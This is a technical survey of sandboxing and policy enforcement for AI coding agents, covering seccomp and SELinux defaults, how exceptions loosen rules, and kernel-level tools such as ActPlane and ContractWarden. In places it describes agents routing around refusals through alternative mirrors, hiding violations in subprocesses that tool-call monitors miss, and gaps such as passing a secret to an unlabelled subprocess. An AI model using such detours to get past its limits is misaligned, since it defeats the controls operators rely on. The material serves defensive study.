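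A synopsis can't specify which file the tool will write, because the path is known only when the agent calls the tool. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small sandbox, which receives a list of allowed paths with every call. A second analysis checks that no operation bypasses its sandbox and that the code can't alter the list.

### Why an agent's calls have no useful bound

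Nginx's code is fixed, so the set of system calls it can make is also fixed, and static analysis can approximate that set. An agent's shell, however, can start any installed program. A filter that covers the shell and everything it starts, and that never breaks a task, has to allow every call that any program the agent might run can make. A coding agent can also write and compile new programs, which could make any system call, so the filter would have to allow the whole interface, apart from calls that the kernel refuses for other reasons.

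Measurements show the union growing well before that point. DeMarinis and colleagues found that the 100 programs in GNU Coreutils, which include commands for copying and deleting files, together need 148 calls, and the 124 in the video package FFmpeg need 167. Their tool, sysfilter, can attach the union to every program in a group or give each program a narrower filter when it starts, but it needs to know the group. Tracing the argument of execve revealed which program would start in only about 30% of cases. They state that sysfilter isn't meant for command interpreters.

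Confine has a similar difficulty. Stony Brook University's *About Confine* says the tool monitors which programs start, instead of covering every program in the image, because most images contain a complete Linux distribution and users may not know which parts they need. In an agent's container, the first minute of monitoring would show little more than a shell and the harness.

The Debian survey partly supports the view that blocking a fixed list of dangerous calls would barely affect ordinary tasks, which use only part of the interface. Only 35 of the 30,398 programs can make the bpf call, which loads eBPF programs, and blocking it would rarely affect a developer. Only 127 can make ptrace, but debuggers need that call, and an agent fixing a bug has a good reason to run a debugger. A short list of blocked calls is still worth having to protect the kernel, even though it allows far more calls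 than the minimal set that these tools compute for a server.

### Policies for one task or one command

A policy for a single task or command could be much narrower. The harness starts each shell command separately, so it could analyse the program and attach a filter before starting it. Going by the Debian figures, a typical filter would allow around 90 calls instead of several hundred. This works best for commands that start no other programs. A test runner starts whatever programs the project's scripts call, and a child process can't loosen the filter it inherits. The harness would therefore have to predict which programs will run or allow the system calls that any of them might need.

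Recording doesn't suit one-off tasks, because they have no earlier run to record. The developer could let the agent do the task once in a disposable copy of the project, then derive the rules from that run. But those rules would permit everything the agent did in the copy, including its mistakes, so the developer would still have to review the run.

Narrower filters would protect the kernel better, but they wouldn't enforce R4 or R5, which depend on the branch and on what the user asked for. To enforce those, the policy for a command must also describe the command's purpose.

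Adam and colleagues tested such policies in three scenarios with a real tool server, each with an unwanted variant. In the first, a developer asks the agent to save an access key in `.env` and add some lines to the shell's start-up file. In the unwanted variant, the model writes `.env` to the wrong folder. In the second, the agent edits code with a tool server that the developer uses for both public and confidential projects, and in the variant the tool secretly reports usage statistics. In the third, the agent copies a `.env` file into a project and pushes the project to GitHub, and in the variant the file contains a real key. The researchers recorded each session once and replayed it under four kinds of protection.

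| Protection | Intended sessions allowed | Unwanted sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with a policy for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Anthropic's fixed sandbox blocked the requested change to the start-up file because such changes are usually harmful. It let the key reach GitHub because it had no way to identify this particular `.env` as sensitive. Static analysis alone blocked the first scenario entirely because it couldn't determine where the tool would write.

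The test replayed only six sessions, and the researchers supplied the correct policy for each one, including whether the file was sensitive. The results therefore show that a system can enforce a suitable policy for each call, but not that a developer or a model would write a suitable one. Separate experiments address translating a developer's written instructions into rules.

The static analysis also doesn't cover shell commands, which make up most of what a coding agent runs. For those, the prototype holds file changes in a temporary layer and checks them when the command ends, and it sends network traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains. Adam and colleagues point out that requests to different addresses within one domain can have very different effects. A proxy that lets the agent push a feature branch to GitHub will therefore also let it push to main.

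## Measurements of default profiles and of how rules are loosened

Tools that derive rules can limit a program to a few dozen system calls, but someone has to run the tools and maintain the rules. Most containers and agents run under the product's default rules, and operators add exceptions when something breaks.

### Docker's default profiles

Docker applies a seccomp filter to every container unless the user overrides it. The filter allows listed system calls and returns a "Permission Denied" error for the rest. According to Docker, it blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls and is "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility".

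The figure of 44 refused calls was already in Docker's documentation in February 2016. The current table of significant refusals has 55 entries, though the filter refuses some of these calls, such as clone and socket, only with certain arguments. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted the allowed calls instead. They found that the filter in Docker 29.5.2 always allows 361 calls, and that the list has 426 names when it includes calls allowed only under some condition.

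Docker gives a reason for each call it refuses. Some calls change things that all containers on a machine share, such as the clock, while others load code into the kernel or let one process inspect another. Docker refuses the io_uring calls because of vulnerabilities that let programs escape containers. In 2026 it began refusing a type of socket that gives access to the kernel's cryptographic code, after a flaw there let a process inside a container gain privileges. On some older architectures, it also had to refuse socketcall, which a program could have used to avoid the check.

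The default filter refuses few system calls because it has to work for databases, compilers and web servers. A filter made only for Nginx could refuse far more, but it would break many other images.

DevPath's *MAC and Seccomp* explains that Docker also applies a default AppArmor or SELinux profile on systems that have one of them. The AppArmor profile, docker-default, allows all file access and network use but denies a few operations, such as mounting file systems and writing to most kernel settings. If the developer runs the agent in a container with the project folder mounted, R1 roughly holds because the agent can't access the rest of the disk. The two default profiles don't help with R2 to R5, since the agent can still read `.env`, contact any server and delete any project file.

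### What a count of allowed calls can show

Each refused call puts some kernel code out of an attacker's reach, so for one program on one kernel, removing calls from the allowed list can only help. Comparing the lengths of two different lists is much less informative.

Blocking some calls adds almost no protection. Docker marks six of the 55 blocked calls it lists as obsolete, and more than half already require an administrative privilege that Docker normally withholds. Other calls matter a great deal, as ioctl did in the Confine experiments. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) describes a later tool whose filters were 20.2% more compact than Confine's but blocked 36.4% more of the calls linked to known vulnerabilities.

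Many attacks also use only allowed calls, and a count of allowed calls does not capture the order in which programs make them. The same survey describes a project that extracted 471 sequences of calls from 106 exploit programs. Matching these sequences could have stopped 60% to 86% of the exploits that Confine's filters missed.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a similar mismatch among sandboxes for AI-generated code. Firecracker, which runs each sandbox as a small virtual machine, had the tightest filter they measured, allowing its own process 55 calls. But both of its vulnerabilities in the period they studied could have let code reach the host. gVisor, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, allowed itself 84 calls and had no such vulnerability in that period. Two vulnerabilities are too few to rank the products, but they show that a flaw can lie in work the program has to do, where refusing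 other calls doesn't help.

As with the generated filters, even the shortest workable list includes the calls that an agent would need to leak `.env`.

### Kubernetes and the setting that stays off

Many organisations use Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, to deploy the same images that their developers test with Docker. By default, Kubernetes runs these containers without a seccomp filter. Datadog Security Labs traces this default to the project's early days in 2016.

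Kubernetes (2021) introduced a setting called SeccompDefault in version 1.22, released in August 2021. It gives any container whose owner hasn't chosen a profile the default filter of the software that runs it. The setting became stable in version 1.27, in 2023, but administrators still have to turn it on for each machine. According to the design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021), no default profile applies "unless configured". When a developer asked whether the project would turn the setting on by default, a maintainer answered that this could break existing workloads on upgrade.

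| System | Seccomp filter if nobody changes anything |
|---|---|
| Docker | Docker's default filter |
| Kubernetes | none |
| Kubernetes with SeccompDefault turned on | the container software's default filter |

So a container can pass its tests under a filter and then run without one in production, with no error to alert anyone.

It is hard to measure how many operators change such defaults. *KubeCap* (2026) provides indirect evidence from capabilities, the separate privileges into which Linux divides the administrator's power. Of 150 Kubernetes projects, 112 left the default capabilities in place, and only 29 followed the strict practice of dropping all of them. The figures don't cover seccomp, but they suggest that people usually keep defaults.

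Products built on Docker can also disable its protections. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that Daytona, one of the sandboxes in their study, starts its containers in privileged mode. That mode turns off Docker's seccomp filter and AppArmor profile, and operators can restore them only by changing Daytona's source code.

### From one denial to a broad rule

A refused system call gives the program very little information. Docker's filter returns "Permission Denied", an error that could also come from SELinux, AppArmor or ordinary file permissions. The operator sees a failed program, perhaps after an upgrade, and has to find out which mechanism refused which request.

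Suppose the agent runs under the SELinux policy from the worked example, and the project's tests need a settings file in the developer's home folder. SELinux refuses, and the kernel writes an entry like this:

```
avc: denied { read } for pid=4127 comm="pytest" name="test-settings.ini"
  scontext=unconfined_u:unconfined_r:agent_t:s0
  tcontext=unconfined_u:object_r:user_home_t:s0 tclass=file permissive=0
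```

The entry contains the file's name, but a SELinux allow rule refers only to types. When the operator feeds the entry to audit2allow, the tool prints:

```
allow agent_t user_home_t:file read;
```

The tests need one file, but `user_home_t` is the default type for files in a home folder. The rule therefore covers the developer's documents and other projects, including their `.env` files. The current project's `.env` stays protected because it has the type `agent_secret_t`, but the rule would also cover a backup copy elsewhere in the home folder.

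The tests then fail again, because opening a file and reading its attributes each require a separate permission. After two or three rounds, the operator may put `agent_t` into permissive mode, so that one run logs every missing permission. If the operator forgets to switch it off, the policy logs violations by `agent_t` but doesn't block them.

The operator could make a narrower exception by declaring a new type, assigning it to this one file, relabeling the file and allowing the agent to read that type. That takes several steps, compared with one command for the broad rule. AppArmor makes the narrow exception easier in this case because its log contains the full path, which the operator can accept as a rule.

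With Docker, the easy exception is much broader. The default filter blocks unshare, which a program uses to get its own separate view of parts of the system. Docker's documentation shows how to run it by adding the option `seccomp=unconfined`, which removes the whole filter. A custom filter that allows only the extra call would be safer, but the operator would have to copy, edit and maintain a long file. Kubernetes recommends a custom profile when its default breaks a workload, but also lists running the workload unconfined as a solution. One security checklist, Tenable's *5.21 Ensure the default seccomp profile is not Disabled*, advises against disabling the filter "unless it causes a problem", so it permits disabling the filter in the very case where an operator would want to.

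These choices tend to loosen a policy over time because people complain when a rule is too strict and something fails. When a rule is too broad, everything works, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. An operator who finds an old exception may also leave it alone, because removing it might break a program that still depends on it.

### Android's policy over successive releases

Android has the best public record of how rules are loosened. It adopted SELinux in 2013 and has enforced it fully since Android 5. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) examines 16,100 changes developers made to Google's base policy between January 2012 and August 2018.

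The researchers counted what they call boxes instead of rules. One rule can cover hundreds of types, so a count of rules would have been misleading. A box is one permission that one subject type has on one object type, for one class of object. A rule that lets two domains read and write files of four types contains 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 boxes.

In one change made between mid-2013 and mid-2015, a Google engineer put every domain into a single unconfined group that could do almost anything. The number of rules fell from 1,000 to 200, while the number of boxes rose from 214,000 to 2,315,000. In a note that began, "Make all domains unconfined. This prevents denials from being generated by the base policy", the engineer promised to tighten the rules over time.

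Google later tightened them. *SEPAL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which the official policy for Android 8 could block almost half of the kernel bugs studied. Starting with a policy that refuses nothing can therefore be a sensible way to introduce confinement, provided someone has the time and authority to tighten it afterward.

Outside that two-year period, Im and colleagues found that both rules and boxes grew roughly exponentially. Growth in boxes doesn't always mean that programs gained access. If Google splits one file type into two and gives a domain the same access to both, the number of boxes doubles but the domain can reach the same files. The growth is better evidence that the policy became harder to understand. By July 2017, the policy had 91 classes of object and 1,603 permissions. Im and colleagues also report that developers commonly run audit2allow on logged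 denials and add whatever rules it prints.

Phone manufacturers then add rules for their own hardware and features. *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (2015), a study of Android 5 phones, found common mistakes in these additions and linked them to scarce expertise and pressure to ship. Yu and colleagues later examined 774 firmware images from 72 manufacturers, with 595,236 added rules. They trained a classifier on Google's policy to flag additions that were risky or unnecessary by Google's standards. It flagged 7,111 distinct rules, accounting for more than 12% of the individual permissions manufacturers had added. The share rose from about 8% in Android 7 to 17.76% in Android 9.

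A rule flagged by the classifier isn't necessarily harmful, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear standard for deciding which rules are. But they used some of the flagged rules in working attacks. One gave them control of the screen-lock password, and another let them communicate with the camera without asking for permission. Four of the seven manufacturers they contacted confirmed the findings.

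They also describe a case in which two added rules together gave ordinary programs a route to a known flaw in a storage driver. Google's policy let only one system process reach the driver. Some manufacturers added one rule that let the process for phone calls communicate with a background service, and another that let that service reach the driver. Someone reviewing either rule alone could easily miss this route, so analysts search the whole policy for paths.

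Some of the flagged rules were left over from debugging and others were for features that Android no longer had, which fits the pattern of exceptions that nobody removes.

### What coding agents can reach by default

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write them, run a command or use the network. Anthropic reports that within weeks users tired of approving these actions, which led the company to add the sandbox.

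Neither the 93% approval rate nor the 84% fall in prompts measures harm. Most of the approved requests may have been reasonable, and the fall in prompts shows only that users were interrupted less often. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users auto-approved about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often. They had largely stopped checking actions in advance, so protection depended more on the sandbox.

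Anthropic has since added an automatic mode that approves safer actions itself. Anthropic reports that this mode stops about 83% of overeager actions before they happen, which is useful for R5 but not a guarantee.

The defaults in the table below apply to commands that the agent runs.

| Product | Can read | Can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its sandbox | files in general, not only the project | the workspace, and a temporary directory | none, until the user allows it |
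| Codex CLI, December 2025 | no limit listed | directories the user has approved | no outgoing connections |
| Claude Cowork | mounted folders | mounted folders, depending on the mode | listed domains |

The row for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, comes from Willison's summary in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). On Linux, Codex used Landlock to limit file access and seccomp to block network access. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine. Anthropic chose this stricter boundary because Cowork's users often can't judge a shell command.

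Other coding agents had different defaults in 2025. Google's Gemini CLI ran commands without a sandbox unless the user turned one on. Cursor began running commands on macOS in a sandbox that let them write to the workspace but blocked internet access. Vendors change such settings often, so these defaults may have changed.

The limits on writing match R1 well. The limits on reading match R2 less well, because Claude Code's default lets a command read `.env` and relies entirely on the closed network to keep the contents from leaving. That works until the developer lets the agent push to the hosting service, as R4 permits. The command can also read the developer's cloud credentials, other projects' secrets and anything else that ordinary permissions allow. If a command can read *r* files and contact *d* servers, there are *r* × *d* combinations of file and destination to consider. Each new server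 adds *r* combinations, and *r* is very large because reading is allowed across the disk.

A developer could reduce *r* by denying reads outside the project, and reads of `.env` if the tests don't need it. Anthropic concluded from an internal exercise with a malicious prompt that limits on file access and outgoing traffic were the only defence that would hold when the user has been tricked into giving the instruction.

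An exception to the sandbox can also be much broader than one server. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. According to Anthropic, a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. The effect is similar to that of Docker's unconfined option, but lasts for only one command.

Claude Cowork comes closer to R5 than the other two. Its mounted folders can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last mode protects the user's files from deletion but not from overwriting. It also blocks the deletion the developer asked for, so someone has to do it by hand.

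### What stricter limits cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder tasks become to complete under stricter defaults. The study ran 12 coding agents, each a model with its harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line problems with automatic checks. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three policies.

Under the open policy, the agent had administrator rights, could write anywhere and had full network access. The middle policy differed only in running the agent as an ordinary user. The strictest policy also made the disk read-only outside the workspace and a few temporary and cache folders, removed the remaining privileges, and limited the network to 205 domains. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, so the agents learned of them only through errors such as a refused web request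 or a failed write.

Under the strictest policy, all 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more. The drop in completion rate ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5 also had the largest cost increase, 167.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest, 16%, but its completion rate fell by 18 points. With three attempts per task, the ranking of the agents isn't reliable, but the overall direction is clear.

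Seven of the tasks had become impossible. Six required writing to a protected folder, for example to install a program there, and one required a file from a blocked website. The table covers the other 82.

| Outcome, % of attempts | Open policy | Ordinary user | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
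| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Of the 7.4 points lost, 5.6 came from taking away administrator rights. An agent on a developer's own computer usually doesn't have those rights, so the remaining 1.8 points, from the file and network limits, may be more relevant to it. That comparison leaves out the impossible tasks and the increase in cost, so it understates the full effect of the restrictions.

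Completion fell mainly on tasks whose official solution no longer worked under the strictest policy. On those 32 tasks, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference the researchers can't distinguish from chance. An organisation could therefore predict much of the drop in completion by running known solutions under a policy before deploying an agent.

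Agents rarely gave up after a refusal. Agents that hit the network limit did so 10.5 times per attempt on average, while those that hit the privilege limit did so 1.4 times. In one task that needed a package for statistical software, most attempts were refused at the package's usual source. The agents then tried one mirror after another until they found an allowed repository that happened to have it. In 200 attempts at two other tasks, the median cost roughly tripled, and almost all of the extra cost came from building such detours.

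Some of the measured losses came from flaws in the benchmark's automatic checks. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite in their workspace, but the check looked only where an administrator would have installed it. After the researchers corrected the check, the task's success rate under the strictest policy rose from 0% to 80.6%. They left this correction out of the main figures, which therefore slightly overstate the losses.

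The experiment measured the drawbacks of the limits, not how well they protect anything. Even the strictest policy let agents read almost every file. Its list of allowed domains, adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code, includes GitHub and every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage. An agent under this policy would satisfy R1 almost completely but could still upload `.env` to a stranger's account.

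The researchers refused to add domains for individual tasks, so the agent could not complete the task that needed a file from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. An operator with a deadline would probably have added the site. Anyone can open an account there and receive files, so that exception would have given the agent another place to send anything it could read.

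## Which instructions to coding agents a kernel can enforce: a survey and experiments

The default limits on coding agents apply to folders and internet domains, but developers write much more specific rules in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which an agent reads when it starts work on a project. Zheng and colleagues examined these files to see which rules an operating system could enforce, then built ActPlane, which enforces them in the kernel with eBPF.

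### What 64 projects ask of their agents

The survey covers 64 popular GitHub repositories as they stood on 23 May 2026. Their 84 instruction files contained 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 (64%) were policies, meaning they require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does. The others only described the project, for example by naming its web framework. The table sorts the policies by what a checker would need to judge compliance.

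| What a checker needs | Share of policies | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| the contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| one system event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| several system events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

In the worked example, R1, R4 and R5 resemble the policies about one event, while R2 and R3 need several.

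Zheng and colleagues call the last three rows "system-observable" and stress that they make up 83% of the policies. A kernel monitor can enforce far fewer. A hook that runs when a program writes a file does little to enforce a preference for one JavaScript keyword over another, and ActPlane leaves such rules to linters, programs that check source code. The two event rows contain 607 policies, or 45%.

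Most policies are also incomplete as written. Of the 1,127 system-observable policies, only 26.4% specify the commands and paths they cover. Another 64.2% depend on facts about the project, such as which command runs the tests, and 9.4% depend on the current task, as in a rule against updating dependencies "without approval". The survey's percentages imply that most of the complete policies concern file contents. Of the 607 policies that a kernel could enforce, only about 80 (13%) are complete. One fixed set of kernel rules for every project would therefore cover little of what developers ask for.

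Language models split the files into statements and assigned the categories. A script checked the extracted text against the source, and separate Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the result. People then reviewed 100 statements, under 5% of the total, and found the labels correct, but reviewers who check an existing label may accept a doubtful one that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The researchers also gave priority to recent AI-agent projects, whose developers may write more instructions for agents than others do. The percentages are best read as rough proportions for projects of this kind.

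### Labels that follow the data

R2 requires label propagation, which means copying labels from object to object whenever data may flow between them. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) describes an operating system built around this idea. Every kernel object, including threads, pieces of memory and the network device, has a label, and the kernel allows an interaction only if the labels permit information to flow that way. HiStar has no superuser, and its Unix-like environment runs almost entirely as an untrusted library, so a bug in that library can't override the labels.

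One of their examples is a virus scanner, which has to read all of a user's private files but has no reason to send them anywhere. The user marks the files with a category of taint. A program must take on the same taint to read them, and can then no longer write to anything untainted, including the network. Only the owner of the category can remove the taint, for instance to let the scan results out. This protects the user even if the scanner is malicious, except against covert channels.

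HiStar also limits how much taint a program may take on. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012), which adopts this limit for a programming language, describes it as a bound on the label of anything the program creates. A program without clearance for a secret can't make a copy of it, even one it couldn't read. The limit also helps shorten the time untrusted code has to exploit covert channels.

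Flume (2007) applied similar controls to standard abstractions such as processes and files, so people could use the controls without moving to a new operating system. Zheng and colleagues follow HiStar and Flume in keeping labels in place unless someone with the right privilege removes them.

When a labelled process writes to an unlabelled file, HiStar refuses the write, whereas ActPlane allows it and labels the file. Ordinary compilers and test runners can therefore work without changes under ActPlane. The drawback is the one-bit leak through a shared file's label, described with the theory of monitors. ActPlane's threat model excludes such side channels.

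### What an ActPlane rule contains

An ActPlane rule links a source to a target. The source is a program, file or network address whose influence matters, and the target is an operation such as starting a program, writing a file or connecting to a server. Each rule also has an effect. `notify` lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a message, `block` refuses the operation before it happens, and `kill` ends the process afterwards. A rule can have a gate, which is a condition on earlier events, and a reason, which the harness passes to the model.

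The kernel keeps a 64-bit mask for each process, file and network address, with one bit for each label. When data may flow from one object to another, the engine combines their masks with a bitwise OR, so the result includes the labels of both. This takes a single machine operation and needs no search through past events.

Rules belong to policy domains, each covering a process and its descendants. A child domain inherits every rule of its parent and may add its own, but can't remove or weaken an inherited one. A checker in the kernel rejects new labels that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule. These limits matter because Zheng and colleagues want the agent to write many of the rules itself, since it has already read the project and can find the test command.

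Any rule loaded before the agent starts counts as higher authority. Rules the agent adds later help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes, but a hijacked agent can leave them out. A developer should therefore load R2 before the agent starts. The agent could add R3 itself if the developer is worried only about forgetfulness.

### The rule for R3

One of the paper's examples comes from a project written in the Go language. Adapted to a Python project, it reads:

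```
source AGENT = exec "agent-shell"

rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "src/**"
  because "Run pytest before committing."
```

The first line labels the agent's shell, and every program it starts inherits the label. The gate opens when a process called pytest exits with status zero. A later write to any file under `src` closes it. If the agent then runs `git commit`, the engine kills the process, and the model receives the reason. The same happens if a script calls `git commit`.

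Unlike the R3 automaton, the rule misses an edit that the agent makes while the tests are running. Under the paper's grammar, the gate opens when the test process exits, and only a later write closes it again, so the agent could commit the untested edit.

The larger problem is that the rule identifies actions by program name. The command `pytest --version` prints a version number and exits with status zero, so it opens the gate without running a test. Running the tests as `python -m pytest` may start a process called python, so the gate would stay closed even after the tests pass. A script can also record a commit through a Git library without starting Git, so nothing matches the target. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the engine does not cover equivalent operations, such as those of a custom Git client, but note that the client's writes and connections remain visible.

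A rule could instead block writes to the files where Git records its branches. That would cover any program that commits, but it would also stop the agent from creating a branch before the tests have passed.

R4 involves one event, but no rule expresses it exactly. The grammar lets a rule match a program and one of its arguments. A rule for `git` with the argument `push` stops every push, including pushes to the feature branch, which R4 allows. A rule for `git` with the argument `main` stops `git diff main`, which changes nothing, and misses a plain `git push` made while main is the current branch.

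### The rule for R2

A rule for R2 can follow the same grammar.

```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"

rule env-stays-local:
  block connect endpoint "*"
  if SECRET unless target "127.0.0.1"
  because "This process may hold data from .env."
```

The exception lets the tests log in to a database on the same machine, at 127.0.0.1. Suppose the agent's label is the mask 01 and the secret's label is 10. The table shows what happens when a failing test writes a password to a report and the agent accidentally commits the report.

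| Event | Mask afterwards |
|---|---|
| the agent's shell starts pytest | pytest: 01 |
| pytest reads `.env` | pytest: 01 OR 10 = 11 |
| pytest writes `report.txt` | `report.txt`: 11 |
| Git reads `report.txt` and commits it | Git's record of the branch: 11 |
| `git push` reads that record and tries to connect | push process: 11, so the kernel refuses |

If the project's settings tell Git to ignore the report, Git never reads a labelled file, and the push succeeds. This improves on the two-state rule, which refuses the push even when the commit is clean.

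However, the rule checks only new connections, so it misses a password sent over one that was already open. It also has the same problem as the two-state rule with test output, which reaches the harness through a pipe (a channel between two processes) and then goes to the model's vendor.

### Over-tainting and its remedy

Labels usually spread further than the data. After pytest reads `.env`, every file it writes gets the secret's label, even a cache that contains only test names. Programs that read the cache get the label too. The University of Washington's *HiStar*, a set of course questions, lists over-tainting as a design challenge and gives the example of a web server that may need Alice's secrecy tag in its label to read her files. If the same process then served Bob, it would still have Alice's tag and could send him nothing.

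In ActPlane, labels accumulate for the whole session. As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess whose inherited labels the engine clears. But a process that has read the password can pass it to the subprocess as a command-line argument. The subprocess then has the password without the label, and the kernel lets it connect to any server.

The paper also states that nobody below the rule's author can remove an inherited safety label. If that applies to fresh subprocesses, the leak is closed, but the remedy does not help with a developer's R2 rule, where over-tainting disrupts the agent's work most. It is safer for the harness to start each command from a process that has never read the secret. This works as long as the harness itself stays untainted, but reading test output may taint it.

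The paper guarantees that if an object has a label, information from the label's source may have reached it. To protect the secret, R2 needs the converse, that every object the information has reached has the label. Clearing labels breaks this converse, even though the paper's stated guarantee still holds.

### Replaying 190 sessions

Zheng and colleagues first tested whether a model could write the rules. GPT-5.5 translated all 607 enforceable policies into rules that compiled, for about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt. A rule that compiles can still be wrong, and people reviewed only 100 of the translations. About 66% of the clauses only notify the agent, so most of the translated rules would let the forbidden action happen.

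The main experiment used 38 policies from 15 repositories. For each policy, a model wrote five short sessions. Two obeyed the policy, including one that looked like a violation. The other three broke it directly, through a script, or through a hidden step inside something that looked harmless. Each of the five protection systems ran on all 190 sessions, and the tested agent could continue for up to five more steps after any warning or refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rules without access to the sessions.

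The other four systems were ActPlane without its explanations, a model that judges each tool call, a set of text patterns applied to tool calls, and FIDES, which tracks information flow between tool calls. A model judged the outcomes, counting a violation as corrected if the system intervened and the agent became aware of the problem.

| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions left alone, of 76 | Correct overall |
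|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| Model judging tool calls | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A system that never intervened would score 40%, because 76 of the 190 sessions needed no intervention. The three systems that work on tool calls scored only slightly higher. They caught almost none of the hidden violations, which happened inside a subprocess after the harness had approved a harmless-looking command. ActPlane's advantage came mainly from the sessions with hidden violations and those that used scripts, which supports checking in the kernel.

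With explanations, the agent complied in 97.7% of the detected cases, compared with only 31.4% without them. The same engine detected a similar share of violations in both conditions, 77.2% with explanations and 75.4% without. An ordinary refusal such as "operation not permitted" contains no information about the policy, and Davidovich and colleagues found that agents respond to such errors by looking for a way round them. Part of the gap in compliance may also come from rules that only notify, since a notification without text has no effect.

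Explanations also led ActPlane to interfere with 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, compared with one without them. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 cases. The researchers showed the rule-writing model the 28 violations ActPlane had missed or failed to correct and had it revise the rules once. The new rules handled 26 of them. The researchers report rerunning only those 28 sessions, so the result doesn't show whether the revised rules interfere with more legitimate work.

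The scoring suits R3 better than R2. For hidden violations, the judge's instructions count a visible notification as success, even though the forbidden action has already happened. After a notification, an agent that committed too early can run the tests and commit again, but an agent that uploaded a password can't undo the upload.

The researchers tested their own system on sessions built around violations that tool-call checks can't detect. In the main run, the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, was both the tested agent and the judge. People reviewed the judgments that the judge had flagged, plus 50 others, and agreed with all of them. In a second run with a DeepSeek model, ActPlane scored 77.4% and the systems ranked in the same order. The ranking therefore seems reliable for these sessions, but the size of the advantage would depend on how often real agents break rules through scripts and subprocesses.

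ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded, and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. On 21 coding tasks from OctoBench, a benchmark of how well agents follow instructions, it raised the score for the user's own requirements by 9.9 points. A second agent wrote and adjusted the rules during those tasks, so some of the gain may come from its advice rather than enforcement.

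### The 361 safety tasks

OpenAgentSafety is a benchmark in which the user asks an agent to do something that requires a harmful act, such as sending out credentials or wiping a system's configuration. For each of its 361 tasks, a model wrote rules from the task description alone, and ActPlane loaded them before the agent started. Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. Zheng and colleagues report that with ActPlane it completed the unsafe act in 28, a reduction of 74%.

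The design made the rules easier to write than they would be in the worked example. The request included the harmful act, so a model could often name the path or command in advance. A model that can do that could also refuse the request. The task description contains no sign of a harmful instruction from a hijacked web page halfway through a session, or of an unrequested deletion, as in R5.

ActPlane also intervened in 16% (roughly 40) of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. In these cases, a rule written from the description matched a harmless operation close to the forbidden one. For 58 of the 361 tasks, the description named nothing that the kernel could observe, and the model wrote no rule.

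The 28 failures fall into three groups, though the paper doesn't count each one:

- Harmful messages. The agent wrote something unsafe to a person and changed nothing on the system that a rule could match.
- Unsafe file content. The agent was allowed to write the file, and the harm lay in the text.
- Effects inside a service. The agent uploaded a file or changed a database in a separate service, and ActPlane had no hook for the operation there.

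A kernel rule on files and connections can't judge the text of a message or a file. In the service cases, the model had written a suitable rule, but the agent reached the same result by a route the rule didn't cover. Zheng and colleagues propose hooks that interpret the service's protocol. R4 has the same problem, because the main branch it protects is on the hosting service.

### A smaller language with a person in charge

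ContractWarden also tracks data in the kernel with eBPF, but its policies are much less expressive. The developer lists the files and folders that matter, and a model proposes one of three settings for each. `allow` adds no restriction, `deny` refuses all supported operations on the file, and `no_egress` lets a process read the file but then bars that process from the network. A person confirms every setting before the task starts, and the program stays blocked until the kernel has loaded the rules. According to *ContractWarden*, this prevents untrusted code from running before it is restricted.

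With `.env` set to `no_egress`, the tests can read the password, and any file they write passes the restriction to its readers. The kernel checks the restriction when a process creates a socket, when it connects, and each time it sends data. A process that connects before reading `.env` therefore cannot send the password over that connection, which closes a gap in ActPlane's rule. The restriction also passes through pipes and local sockets between programs.

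None of the three settings allows exceptions for particular servers. If the tests reach their database through a local socket, the database process may acquire the restriction and lose its own network access. The language can't express R3 or R4. For R5, `deny` is too broad because it blocks reading and editing along with deletion, and an agent must read and edit files to fix bugs in them.

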